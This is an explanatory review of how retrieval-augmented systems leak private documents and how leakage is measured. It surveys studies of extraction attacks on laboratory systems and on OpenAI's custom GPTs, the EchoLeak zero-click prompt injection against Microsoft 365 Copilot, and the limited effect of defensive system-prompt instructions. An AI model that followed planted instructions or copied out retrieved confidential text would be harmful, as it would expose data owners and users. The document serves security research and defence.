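# How Passage Size, Ranking and Prompt Design Affect Data Leakage in Retrieval-Augmented Systems

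## How a retrieval system builds an answer from private documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique dating from 2020, answers questions using a language model and a searchable collection of documents called the knowledge base. A search component finds the pieces of text it rates as most similar to the question and places them in the model's input with the question. The model writes its answer from both. Companies use RAG to run assistants over their own handbooks, contracts and email because the model can answer from documents that were not in its training data, without being retrained when a document changes.

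If the knowledge base is private, the retrieval system copies confidential text into a model's input based on an automatic relevance score. A few settings determine which text it copies and how much. Engineers mostly choose these settings for answer quality or leave them at the vendor's defaults.

### Passages and embeddings

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages (vendors and most papers say "chunks"), since a whole file is usually too long and too mixed in content to search well. Engineers measure passages in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes; 300 tokens come to a little over 200 English words. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages, so nearly every sentence in a long file appears in two passages. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge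 bases* gives a default of about 300 tokens, with cuts between sentences, for Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on language models. An operator can change the size, and on Bedrock can also keep each document whole. A system's retrieval granularity is the size and kind of unit that it retrieves.

Bedrock also has a hierarchical option. The system searches over small "child" passages, because short texts match more precisely, and then replaces each match with the larger "parent" passage around it. This matters for privacy because the model also receives surrounding text that did not itself match the question.

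Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. These vectors are stored in an index. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the system searches the index for the nearest passages. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question but has a semantic similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has a keyword overlap of 40% but a semantic similarity of only 28%. The similarity score doesn't measure whether a text is confidential or whether the answer needs it.

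### Search, reranking and the cut

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, an early study of leakage from these systems, write the search step as

R(q, D) = {d in D : dist(e_q, e_d) is among the k smallest}

where q is the question, D the knowledge base, d a stored passage, and e_q and e_d the vectors of the question and the passage. The number k is the retrieval depth, meaning how many passages go on to the model. Bedrock returns up to five by default, as AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* sets out. OpenAI's search interface returns up to ten, and the file-search tool that OpenAI built for its Assistants interface adds up to 20 to the model's input. Five passages of 300 tokens are 1,500 tokens of company text per question; twenty passages of 800 can be 16,000.

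An operator can also set a similarity threshold, a minimum score that excludes any passage below it even if there is room for more. The default threshold in the Assistants tool is zero, so weak matches are not excluded, and a question that only one document can answer may still bring in many loosely related ones.

Most current products do more than this single search. A query rewriter rewords the user's question to search better. In OpenAI's example, a polite sentence about the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". A second model, called a reranker, then reorders the passages that the first search found, usually before the system cuts the list to its final length. In Microsoft's "agentic retrieval", part of Azure AI Search, a language model breaks the question and chat history into several smaller searches that run at the same time. The system reranks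 the results of each search and merges them. In a cost estimate, Microsoft assumes three searches per question, with up to 50 passages reranked in each. A single question can therefore produce up to 150 candidate passages (fewer if the searches overlap), some of them found with search terms the user never typed.

### The prompt and the answer

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for leakage, describes a full modern pipeline as a rewriter, retriever, reranker and summariser, in that order. The summariser condenses the passages, and the result goes into the model's input with the question. The input normally also includes the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions on who the assistant is, what tone it takes and what it should refuse. Prompt construction is the choice of which instructions, passages and user text the input contains, in what form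 and in what order.

The whole process fits on one line:

answer = M(system prompt, R(q, D), q)

M is the language model, q is the user's message, and D is the knowledge base, already split into passages. R is the entire retrieval stage, including the rewriter, threshold, reranker and k, so R(q, D) is the small set of passages it returns. Zeng and colleagues use the same form without the system prompt.

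Two features of the line matter for leakage. First, the user's message appears twice, as input to the search and to the model, so whoever writes it has some influence over both. Second, no symbol represents the user's identity. Unless the operator builds that identity into R, two people who type the same question get the same passages, whatever their rank or department.

### A question about parental leave

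In this invented example, a staff member asks the company assistant how many weeks of parental leave the firm gives and how much notice it requires. The knowledge base holds the staff handbook and a shared folder of minutes from the personnel team's meetings. One 600-token set of minutes begins with a paragraph on the new notice period for parental leave. Near the end, it names a colleague who is off work until May after an operation and gives the diagnosis.

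The search ranks three handbook passages first and the minutes fourth. The model receives all four, along with a fifth passage about holidays. It correctly answers sixteen weeks, with eight weeks' notice, and doesn't mention the colleague. But its input included the medical note, which it didn't need to answer the question.

| Setting | In the example | Effect on the medical note |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator indexed | Handbook and minutes | Without the minutes there is no note to find |
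| Passage size | Up to 800 tokens | The minutes form one passage, so the note travels with the leave rule; at 300 tokens the two would separate |
| Retrieval depth | k = 5 | Fourth place is good enough; at k = 3 the minutes stay out |
| Similarity threshold | 0 | The minutes score 0.45 and pass; a threshold of 0.5 would stop them |
| Reranker | None | One could push the minutes down, or up, since they state the newest rule |
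| System prompt | "Do not discuss colleagues" | None on what the model receives; possibly some on what it writes |

The alternatives in the table are less safe than they look. Cutting the minutes at 300 tokens turns the second half into a separate passage about a person on sick leave. That passage is fairly similar to a question about parental leave, so with k at five it might well be retrieved on its own. A threshold of 0.5 might also exclude a handbook passage that the answer needs.

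### What the model receives and what the user receives

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines verbatim leakage as sensitive text from the knowledge base appearing in the response. By this definition, nothing has leaked yet in the parental-leave case. The paper describes a similar accident in which sensitive text does reach the response. Someone asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes identifiable details of a particular patient.

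The staff member cannot easily tell how close the answer came to revealing private data, because products generally show the answer and hide the model's input. OpenAI's *File search* returns the answer with references to the files it used, but omits the search results unless the developer asks for them. In a sample response from OpenAI, the field for those results is empty. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works over a company's mail and files, adds references to company data to the user's prompt, and TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes that the user does not see this addition.

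The gap between the two quantities can be large even under attack. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 requests designed to extract text to a test system holding emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. With k set to two, the searches could pass at most 500 different emails to GPT-3.5-turbo, and they passed 452. Only 121 of the 250 requests produced output that closely resembled the stored text. That model is long out of date, and a newer one may close much of the gap, but the number of emails retrieved depends on R, while the number of requests that produce such output also depends on M.

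The retrieved passages matter as well as the answer, because once the note is in the input, only the model's behaviour and any filter on the output can keep it from the user. For this reason, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers, list the leakage of retrieved passages and the leakage of answers as separate risks with different remedies. However, they define the first partly by what appears in the response, which blurs the distinction. They also warn that conversation histories and logs can hold sensitive text that a later question draws out.

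Sometimes an organisation forbids the model itself to process certain text. In its compliance documentation, Microsoft promises that data a user may not access is neither "returned to the user" nor "used by a large language model". A fault in Copilot that Microsoft identified in January 2026 shows why the second part of that promise is needed. TechInformed reported that Copilot Chat was drawing on messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, although the messages carried confidentiality labels and the companies had set up controls to prevent this. By that account, users received text from their own mailboxes that they could already open, but the model had processed text that policy barred it from using. Microsoft has since deployed a fix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

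### Three ways for private text to get out

Researchers use "leakage" for several different events. In three of them, retrieved text reaches someone who should not have it. The quickest way to tell these three apart is to check whether q, D, or neither contains hostile text.

**Bulk copying by an authorised user.** In this attack, the hostile text is in q. A subscriber to a licensed medical database may ask it questions but may not copy the whole database. Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who can only send messages and collect replies, and who does not know how the system is configured. The attacker tries to collect as many different passages as possible in a fixed number of rounds (200 in their experiments). Such a message, called an extraction request, must do two things because q appears twice: steer the search towards passages the attacker does not yet have, and get the model to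 reproduce them. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems and found that only 16 model an authorised user. They consider this a serious gap because the greatest extraction risk to a licensed collection comes from its legitimate subscribers.

**Documents can reach a user who has no right to them** without any attack, as in the parental-leave case. Bodea and colleagues explain that people put personal details into files without realising that the files will later be indexed, and that many organisations give staff access to all stored documents. They also found much less research on unauthorised insiders than on removing personal data from documents. The obvious remedy is a permission filter, and Microsoft says that Copilot retrieves only content that the current user is authorised to access. However, such a filter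 can only enforce existing permissions. If someone has saved the minutes in a folder open to all staff, the filter will let the assistant pass them to the model.

An outsider can extract private text by planting a document in D, perhaps by emailing it to the company, that contains instructions aimed at the model. When an employee later asks an ordinary question, the search returns the planted text alongside private passages. The model follows the instructions and puts private text where the outsider can collect it, and the employee may not notice. Smuggling instructions into a model's input in this way is called prompt injection. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists "confused-deputy behaviors" among attacks on privacy. A confused deputy is an old security term for a program that uses its own access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them, as the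 system does here for the outsider.

Many papers study planted text, but most address a question other than data leakage. Liu and colleagues count 39 papers that assume an attacker who can write to the knowledge base. The largest group in their survey is 47 papers on poisoned documents, injected instructions and source attribution. These papers test whether a system can be made to produce wrong answers, hijacked actions or false citations. None of them reports an attacker recovering protected text, so a system could pass all of their tests and still leak its private documents.

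Papers often discuss three related problems alongside these. Training-data leakage comes from the model's weights and could happen even with an empty knowledge base. Zeng and colleagues found that adding retrieval reduced it. Membership inference aims only to establish whether a particular document is in the collection, but that alone can do harm when the document is a patient's record, as in an example from Arzanipour and colleagues. In embedding inversion, someone who has obtained the stored vectors runs a decoder over them to reconstruct the text, without using the language model. Liu and colleagues note that encrypting the vectors does not stop the model from quoting passages to a user.

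## What counts as a leak and how it is measured

To measure leakage, researchers first have to decide what in an answer counts as private text. Some compare the answer's wording with that of the stored documents. Others ask whether a reader would learn a private fact from the answer, however it is phrased. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same answer.

### Wording and facts

Verbatim leakage is output that reproduces stored text word for word or nearly so. Fact recovery means learning the private information in a document, whatever the wording of the answer. For example, if the personnel minutes in the parental-leave example contain the sentence "Maria Keller will be off work until 12 May after an operation for thyroid cancer", and the assistant tells a member of staff "Maria Keller has had thyroid cancer surgery, and her sick leave ends on 12 May", that is fact recovery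 but not verbatim leakage.

That answer reveals the name, the illness, the operation and the date, which is everything the sentence contained. But the two sentences never share more than two words in a row, so a test that looks for ten or twenty consecutive words in common does not detect the leak.

Some tests, such as ROUGE-L, allow other words between the matching ones. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Here that series is "Maria Keller 12 May", four of the fifteen words in the stored sentence. The recall version of the score divides the number of matched words by the length of the stored text, which gives 0.27. Zhang and colleagues count a leak only above 0.5, so they would not record one here either.

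The problem is worse with passages of realistic length. The minutes were 600 tokens long, or about 450 words. An answer that quoted only the sentence about Keller, word for word, would match 15 of those words and score 0.03. Recall over a whole passage measures how much of the passage leaked, which is useful to a publisher worried about bulk copying but is a poor guide to the harm done to Keller.

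Another option is to compare meanings. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) turns the answer and the sensitive passage into vectors and calculates their similarity, much as the search step does. In one configuration of the paper's defence, BLEU-1, which measures single words in common, was 0.039, which suggests near-perfect protection, but the similarity score was 0.714. The higher score doesn't prove a leak. An answer that named Keller but got the illness wrong would probably score high too, because it would still be about a colleague's sick leave. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, use both kinds of score because word overlap misses rephrased information, while a meaning-based score may overlook direct copying.

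To score facts directly, researchers need a list of the private facts and a way to recognise them in an answer. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studies research agents whose searches can expose private documents, uses a language model to compare each claim an adversary makes with the hidden facts. The model labels the claim as, for example, a full match, a partial match, or public or generic information. "40 dollars" is a full match for a hidden "$40". If the hidden fact is that 40% of a firm's former software developers relocated in 2023, a claim that the firm has a private 40% figure related to relocation gets an intermediate label, because it reveals the value and part of the context. A plausible guess that anyone could make doesn't count as a leak.

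A test for exact matches would have missed 12 of the 100 leaking outputs that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. Of the 200 outputs they labelled by hand, 88 contained both an exact match and a full disclosure of meaning, 100 contained neither, and 12 gave away sensitive information without any exact match. The sample mixes retrieval systems with agents' memories and tools, so 12% isn't the miss rate for retrieval alone.

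### All of the passages or any of them

One request usually retrieves several passages, and the answer may reveal only some of them. Complete extraction is the share of requests whose answers reveal every retrieved passage, and any extraction is the share whose answers reveal at least one.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) used both measures on agents that store earlier users' queries. With 30 attack requests and 200 stored records, the rates of complete extraction and any extraction were both 83% for a healthcare agent, and were 87% and 90% for a shopping agent. When a request extracted anything from these agents, the extraction was nearly always complete.

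Huang and colleagues found a very different pattern in a small retrieval system that passed two documents to the model for each request. Across five models, complete extraction ranged from 0% to 21% and any extraction from 80% to 98%. For three of the models the figures were 0% and 80%, so the reported success rate of the same attacks depended heavily on which measure was used. The collection held only five documents, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to a company's system.

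"Attack success rate" is a looser term, so its definition is worth checking each time. Qi and colleagues count a request as successful if a language model judges the answer informative and the search returned at least one item from the attacker's target set. When the target is the whole collection, a correct answer about the length of parental leave meets both conditions. Zhang and colleagues stopped using the term for their own measure to avoid confusion with its usual meaning in security research.

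### Measuring a whole series of requests

An attacker trying to copy a collection sends many requests, and much of what comes back may repeat what they already have. The LeakDojo framework, published by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, therefore scores a series of requests as a whole. It separates the retrieval system, the attack and the defence so that a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed.

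They ran six published attacks, with 200 requests each, on four collections: SciFact (5,183 scientific documents), NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents), FiQA (57,638 financial documents) and the Enron emails (577,401). Each document or email was a single passage. They tested six models on all four collections and eight more on NFCorpus only. Every extraction request had a part that changed, meant for the search, and a fixed instruction for the model. The main results are averages over three pipelines: search alone, search with a reranker, and search with a reranker and a query rewriter.

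Let N be the number of requests and k the retrieval depth. For request i, let C_i be the set of retrieved passages and L_i the passages in C_i that leaked, meaning that their ROUGE-L recall in the answer exceeds 0.5. The three main measures are then:

retrieval coverage = |C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_N| / (k × N)

leak-trigger rate = (number of requests for which L_i is not empty) / N

cumulative leakage = |L_1 ∪ L_2 ∪ … ∪ L_N| / (k × N)

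The symbol ∪ merges the sets, so a passage that appears ten times counts once. Retrieval coverage depends only on the search. It is the number of different passages the requests retrieved, divided by the maximum they could have retrieved. Cumulative leakage is the number of different passages the attacker obtains, divided by the same maximum. The leak-trigger rate counts any extraction, including near copies.

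Zhang and colleagues also tested cut-offs other than 0.5. On SciFact, with OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack's cumulative leakage was 52.1% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 52.0% with 0.9. They explain that a model that obeys the instruction tends to copy whole passages, and one that refuses copies nothing, so few answers fall in between. This explanation fits the Enron emails less well. A different attack on the same model scored 24.8% on them with a cut-off of 0.3 and 12.0% with 0.9.

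### Cumulative leakage as a product

The central finding about these measures is that cumulative leakage comes close to the leak-trigger rate multiplied by retrieval coverage. This table uses the paper's results to check that finding. The letters stand for three of the attacks, and the product column is the leak-trigger rate times retrieval coverage.

| Attack, model and collection | Leak-trigger rate | Retrieval coverage | Product | Measured cumulative leakage |
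|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Gemini-3-flash, SciFact | 99.5% | 52.9% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| A, Gemini-3-flash, Enron | 100% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| A, DeepSeek-V3, Enron | 12.0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| B, Gemini-3-flash, NFCorpus | 34.5% | 30.3% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| C, Qwen-3-8B, Enron | 27.5% | 47.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

The excellent fits for attack A on Gemini-3-flash are weaker evidence than they look. If every answer reveals all the passages retrieved for it, the leaked and retrieved passages are the same, so the two measures must agree. The product rule adds information only when a fair number of requests fail.

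An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides a better test. It paired each of six ways of steering the search with each of six instructions, on SciFact with Qwen-3-8B. In nine of the 36 pairings, between 30% and 60% of requests triggered a leak. In those nine, the product was within 5.3 percentage points of the measured value, and in most of them within about one point, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate.

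Repetition is a likely reason the rule fails badly for attack B on NFCorpus. Coverage of 30.3% means that each different passage came up about 3.3 times on average, so a passage that didn't leak the first time had further chances to. If each appearance carried an independent 34.5% chance of leaking, about three-quarters of the different passages would leak at least once, and cumulative leakage would be about 23%. The measured 17.7% lies between that figure and the product. Averaging over three pipelines also adds some error, because a product of averages generally differs from an average of products.

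For Attack C, the leak-trigger rate could instead overstate what the attacker gained, because a request counts as a trigger even if only one passage leaks. This would happen if most of the successful answers revealed only one or two of their passages.

Although the split is approximate, it shows where a low score comes from. Attack A's cumulative leakage on the Enron emails was 88.3% with Gemini-3-flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Coverage fell only from 88.4% to 75.4%, while the leak-trigger rate fell from 100% to 12.0%. DeepSeek-V3 still received most of the retrievable emails but mostly didn't copy them out. An operator who switched to a model that follows such prompts more often could lose that protection without changing the search. Measurement error aside, cumulative leakage can't exceed either coverage or the leak-trigger rate, so bringing either one close to zero is enough to keep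 leakage low, at least for verbatim copying.

### What the percentages are shares of

These formulas divide by the number of requests times the retrieval depth, not by the size of the collection. With five passages per request, 200 requests can retrieve at most 1,000 different passages. The 88.3% on Enron, the highest score in the main results, is therefore about 883 of the collection's 577,401 emails, or 0.15%.

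The value of five for k is an inference. Zhang and colleagues list ten candidate passages and five final ones in their settings, and k most likely refers to the final ones. If k were ten, the attacker would have about 1,766 emails, which is still only 0.31%.

A lower score can mean the attacker took a larger share of the collection. The same attack on the same model scored 50.1% on NFCorpus, which is about 501 documents. NFCorpus holds only 3,633 documents, so the attacker took nearly 14% of it.

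Coverage also depends on the number of requests. In a longer run of the same attack, Zhang and colleagues report coverage of 30.4% after 500 requests, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. These figures rise with the number of requests, so they are presumably shares of the collection. It must be one of the two small collections, since 500 requests that each retrieve five passages can return at most 2,500. An attacker who can keep sending requests can therefore reach most of a collection of a few thousand documents.

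When retrieval depth (k) increases, the percentage of passages leaked can fall even as the number leaked rises. Over 200 requests, cumulative leakage of 60% at k = 3 is 360 passages, while 50% at k = 10 is 1,000. A paper that varies k should therefore report the number of passages as well as the percentage.

### What papers on protection measure

Most research on protecting retrieval systems uses none of these measures for its main result. For their October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues searched three databases for work up to July of that year and narrowed 8,978 records to 118 papers that test a protection and report a numerical result for it. Thirty-two annotators took part, and two of them read each paper independently. They classified it by its primary endpoint, meaning the event its main result measures, regardless of its title.

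The main figure measures the disclosure or reconstruction of protected content in only 21 of the 118 papers (17.8%). In 14 of these, the figure comes from the text a user receives. Eight of the 14 measure copied or closely paraphrased wording, and six measure identifiers such as names and phone numbers. The remaining seven of the 21 measure reconstruction by other routes, such as from stored vectors. Of the other 97 papers, 26 measure whether the system withholds a document or an answer, and 18 measure whether someone can detect that a system used a particular collection.

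Papers on the same type of protection can measure different things. Forty papers rerank passages or apply a similarity threshold, and their main results fall into five of the survey's seven categories. The main results of the 39 papers that summarise or otherwise transform the retrieved text fall into six. A claim that "summarising improves protection" could therefore refer to copied words, blocked documents or resistance to false information.

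Almost everyone reports success. By the count of Liu and colleagues, 108 papers (92%) found that their protection helped, nine had mixed results and one found that it made things worse. They don't conclude that the problem is nearly solved, and the way the papers ran their tests supports them:

- Authors nearly always tested their own defence, against attacks they had set up themselves.
- The most common test collections were public question-answering sets, led by Natural Questions (35 papers) and HotpotQA (31). Only 12 papers used the Enron emails.
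- In 51 papers the attacker had a single request. In 11, the attacker could send several and adapt them to the answers.
- The survey raised high concern about 72 papers because they gave single figures with no measure of uncertainty.

Results are less favorable in the 14 papers whose main measurement comes from the answer itself. Seven of the eight papers on wording report an improvement, but only three of the six on identifiers do. An adaptive attacker still recovered protected information in five of the 14 papers, compared with only two of the other 104, though many of those 104 did not test for this.

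### Copying and fact recovery under an output guard

Liu and colleagues also built a testbed to evaluate one protection on several measures at once. It holds 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about the facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. The search passes three passages to the model. The main model is Qwen3-8B. Phi-4-14B was used for replication, and Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B for exploratory runs. All four are small open-weight models, much less capable than the best current ones.

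The testbed had four protections: a permission filter, a similarity threshold, an instruction to summarise, and an output guard. The guard checks the finished answer against the protected documents and removes any stretch that matches eight consecutive words. Operators like it because it barely affects ordinary use. On everyday questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy score was 0.349 without the guard and 0.346 with it.

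The attacker then had three requests per document and could adapt each one to the earlier answers. The results cover the 40 documents that the search found.

| Model | Output guard | Answers copying 20 tokens in a row | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Off | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | On | 0.0% | 31.7% |

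With the guard on, Qwen3-8B copied nothing by the 20-token test but still revealed 58 of 120 hidden facts. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval (37% to 61%) is far from zero.

The 0.0% follows almost directly from the design. If the guard deletes every match of eight words, a match of twenty tokens can hardly survive, so the test mostly confirms that the program works. Shorter matches did survive in a separate experiment that combined the guard with the permission filter on four small models. With vector search, 16% to 27% of answers still contained a run of five matching tokens.

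Measured leakage depended heavily on the number of requests. Under the guard, Qwen3-8B had leaked 3.3% of the hidden facts after one request, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A study that allowed this attacker one request would have reported almost no leakage, and 51 of the 118 surveyed papers allow only one.

The fact measure can undercount or overcount recovery. It counts only exact answers, and when Liu and colleagues compared it with human judgement, it caught only 51.8% of the answers in which people saw some recovery. This suggests the true figure could be higher than 48.3%. The measure can also overcount because a model may be able to supply facts from Wikipedia without the document. Qwen3-8B gave 24.2% of the expected answers to a separate set of ordinary questions when it had no documents. But prior knowledge can't explain all of the recovery. In a related run with seven requests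 and no guard, recovery was 43.3 percentage points higher with the document than without it.

The guard did better on this model when human raters judged a separate sample of answers without knowing which protection was on. With the guard, the share of answers with substantial recovery of the source's content fell from 66.7% to 38.9% for Phi-4-14B and from 33.3% to zero for Qwen3-8B. Each percentage is based on 18 answers, and substantial recovery is a stricter test than recovery of one short fact, which would be enough in Keller's case.

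## What has been shown on commercial products

Commercial products are harder to study than a testbed like the one Liu and colleagues built, because the vendor controls most of the pipeline and shows little of it. The public evidence is a few tests on custom chatbots, mostly OpenAI's, and some security flaws that vendors and researchers disclosed.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Many papers that report results for a commercial model did not test a commercial retrieval product. In the formula answer = M(system prompt, R(q, D), q), a researcher can pay a vendor for access to M and build everything else, as *LeakDojo* did with Gemini-3-flash. Those runs are useful for measuring how readily the model copies out its input, but they can't give a leakage rate for any assistant that Google sells, because they didn't use Google's own search stage, instructions or filters.

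*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini inside retrieval systems that the researchers had built. When the system prompt included a simple defensive instruction, earlier attacks extracted almost nothing from any of the three. The paper's own newer attack was highly effective against systems running on commercial models. The experiment didn't include any vendor's own assistant, so neither result shows how well office assistants from Anthropic or Google resist these attacks.

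Researchers have good reasons to test attacks only in the laboratory. *SNAPRAG* (2026), an attack paper from November, states that its experiments did not target commercial retrieval systems, live interfaces or private user data, so its results also come from laboratory systems.

A product test sends requests to the service as the vendor runs it, so the model, the search and any filters are the ones that customers get. The result applies to the product, at least on the day of the test, but it rarely shows which component was responsible.

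### OpenAI's customised GPTs in March 2024

GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users can customise. The person who makes one, known as the builder, writes its instructions, uploads up to 20 files as its knowledge base and chooses its tools, and can then publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Qi, Sahu and colleagues, tested 25 of these GPTs in March 2024 for *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. They picked GPTs from fields with sensitive data, including law, finance, medicine and cyber security. The GPTs refused the extraction request that had worked on the team's laboratory systems, or returned nothing. A request written for the product then made all 25 leak stored text, 17 at the first request and eight at the second. Each request yielded about 750 words of that text on average.

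The 100% figure is the share of GPTs that leaked something, not how much of their text leaked. To measure how much text leaks, the researchers sent 100 requests to each of two other GPTs. One held the Harry Potter novels, and the requests targeted the first book. The researchers built the other from recent Wikipedia articles.

| | First Harry Potter book | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 77,000 words | 1,569,000 words |
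| Share recovered | 41.73% | 3.22% |
| Words recovered | about 32,000 | about 50,500 |
| New words per request | about 320 | about 505 |

The attack extracted 13 times as large a percentage of the book as of the Wikipedia collection. It extracted over 50% more words from Wikipedia, but these made up a smaller share because the collection is about 20 times as long as the book.

The 41.73% also depends on what the recovered text is measured against. That GPT held all seven novels, more than a million words in total, so the recovered part of the first book was only about 3% of its knowledge base, close to the figure for Wikipedia. The GPT may have released more than was counted, because the researchers kept only the start of each output, where text from the first book appeared. The 41.73% would matter to the first book's publisher, but the 3% is more useful to an operator who wants to know how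 much of a whole knowledge base 100 requests can extract.

The two runs differed in more than collection size. The questions about the novel went through it chapter by chapter, while the Wikipedia questions were general. The model had probably also seen the novels in training, so some of the text could have come from memory. The researchers chose Wikipedia articles written after 1 November 2023 to make that unlikely.

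The recovered share grew as the requests went on, so both totals might have risen with more requests. Usage limits slow an attacker, but perhaps not enough. In a later study of GPTs, each paid account could send 40 prompts every three hours. At 750 words a request, an attacker would still get 30,000 words in that time, including repeats.

### Leaks outside the answer

In that later study, *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024, and found that 23.79% came with uploaded files. For 1,466 GPTs, they also recorded the messages between OpenAI's servers and the user's browser. These messages contained the contents of 55.3% of the uploaded files.

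This kind of leak doesn't depend on the model. It happened before the answer appeared on the screen, so a guard that checks only the finished answer could not have stopped it. Shen and colleagues classify it as excessive information exposure, a common fault in web services. They recommend that OpenAI redesign the interface so that the server leaves out data the page does not need.

They found a more serious flaw in how GPTs controlled access to whole files. Builders can switch on Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model run code on the uploaded documents. In a random sample of 450 GPTs with files, it was on in 296, and the researchers obtained original files from 284 of them (95.95%). They obtained none from the 154 GPTs where it was off. They estimated that about 79,800 GPTs in the store were vulnerable. They reviewed 566 of the PDFs by hand and judged that 163 infringed copyright, including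 textbooks from major publishers. The files they obtained also included a listed company's internal documents.

This test points more clearly to a single setting than most product tests do, though that setting isn't one of the retrieval settings. Passage length and reranking quality make no difference when someone can download the original file. The zero for GPTs without the tool covers only original files, and the contents could still reach the browser through the search messages.

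Six of the 12 GPTs that resisted did so because their builders had told them not to disclose their files (the other six had a technical fault that blocked all downloads). Shen and colleagues tested those instructions on their own GPTs, with four test files in each. An explicit ban on downloading or copying files blocked every download under two system prompts and let one of the four files through under a third. Another instruction blocked every download under one system prompt and none under the other two, so a builder who copies an instruction that worked on another GPT could easily end up with no protection.

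Shen and colleagues also used the file lists in the network messages to check GPTs' answers about their own files. When prompted to name the files, GPTs were 84% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65% accurate with it off. Some omitted files, and others listed files that did not exist. This makes the results of earlier studies less certain, because those studies generally counted an attack as successful if the GPT printed a file's name or contents, and had no way to verify either. One of them, by Su and colleagues, reported success on 41.2% of 1,000 GPTs. Qi, Zhang and colleagues reported 100%, but the two studies used different requests and chose GPTs differently, so the gap is not evidence of a trend.

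OpenAI acknowledged the report from Shen and colleagues, who do not mention a fix. The rates they measured, like the March 2024 results, are best treated as describing the service when it was tested, because OpenAI can change a hosted service at any time without announcing it.

### GPTs, Coze and Dify in 2026

GPTs still leaked data in a test from August 2026, but by a different route. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPTs with Coze and Dify, two other platforms for building assistants. The assistants tested were agents, meaning that the model chose among several tools, such as a search over health documents or a database of emails, and wrote the search terms itself. The model therefore reworded the user's request before searching, which tends to remove detail and return the same records repeatedly.

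The researchers attacked private agents they had built themselves. This kept strangers' data out of the experiment and let them score the output against the exact documents each agent held. Every agent had a system prompt with a defensive instruction, and the attacker could make up to 200 requests.

The attack extracted data from all three platforms: GPTs, Coze and Dify. GPTs leaked less than the other two on some collections, while Coze and Dify generally leaked more, especially from the health documents and a set of legal material.

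In a laboratory agent with the same health documents, the attack reached 82% on the paper's coverage measure, which reflects how much distinct source content comes back. A system prompt that told the agent to reject extraction requests cut that to 58%. Results were stable across GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences between the platforms probably come from the software around the model. The researchers give the same explanation, but they couldn't inspect the platforms to confirm it.

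These percentages come from small collections. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the laboratory collection from 200 records to 1,000 and kept the attacker's limit at 200 requests, coverage held steady up to 500 records and then fell. A company with tens of thousands of documents would probably leak a much lower percentage, but perhaps no fewer records.

The paper also compares the attack with heavy ordinary use of the same laboratory agent. Two hundred expert-level medical exam questions reached 41% coverage and a thousand reached 53%, while 200 attack queries reached 82%. Some of the text an attacker collects is therefore text the assistant would give to people with genuine questions anyway, a little at a time, and the attack is bulk copying by an authorised user.

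### Security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The tests so far involve custom chatbots with a fixed set of files. An enterprise assistant searches live mail and documents, so an attacker can plant text for it to retrieve. EchoLeak is the best-known attack of this kind on a commercial product.

Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the team told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and published details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open a link or do anything else unusual. Text from an outsider's email and a company's own data could end up in the same model input, and the outsider's text could then cause Copilot to send the data out.

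According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the flaw could expose anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph (the interface to a company's mail, files and other records), and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Documents that were not in the context were therefore not at risk.

Retrieval settings therefore affect how much data one such attack can take. If the search gives the model 20 passages, all 20 are exposed, even if the answer needed only one. The chat history is also exposed and may repeat private text from earlier answers, so a strict limit on the current search would not prevent all leakage. These are inferences from the list of exposed data, and neither company has published measurements.

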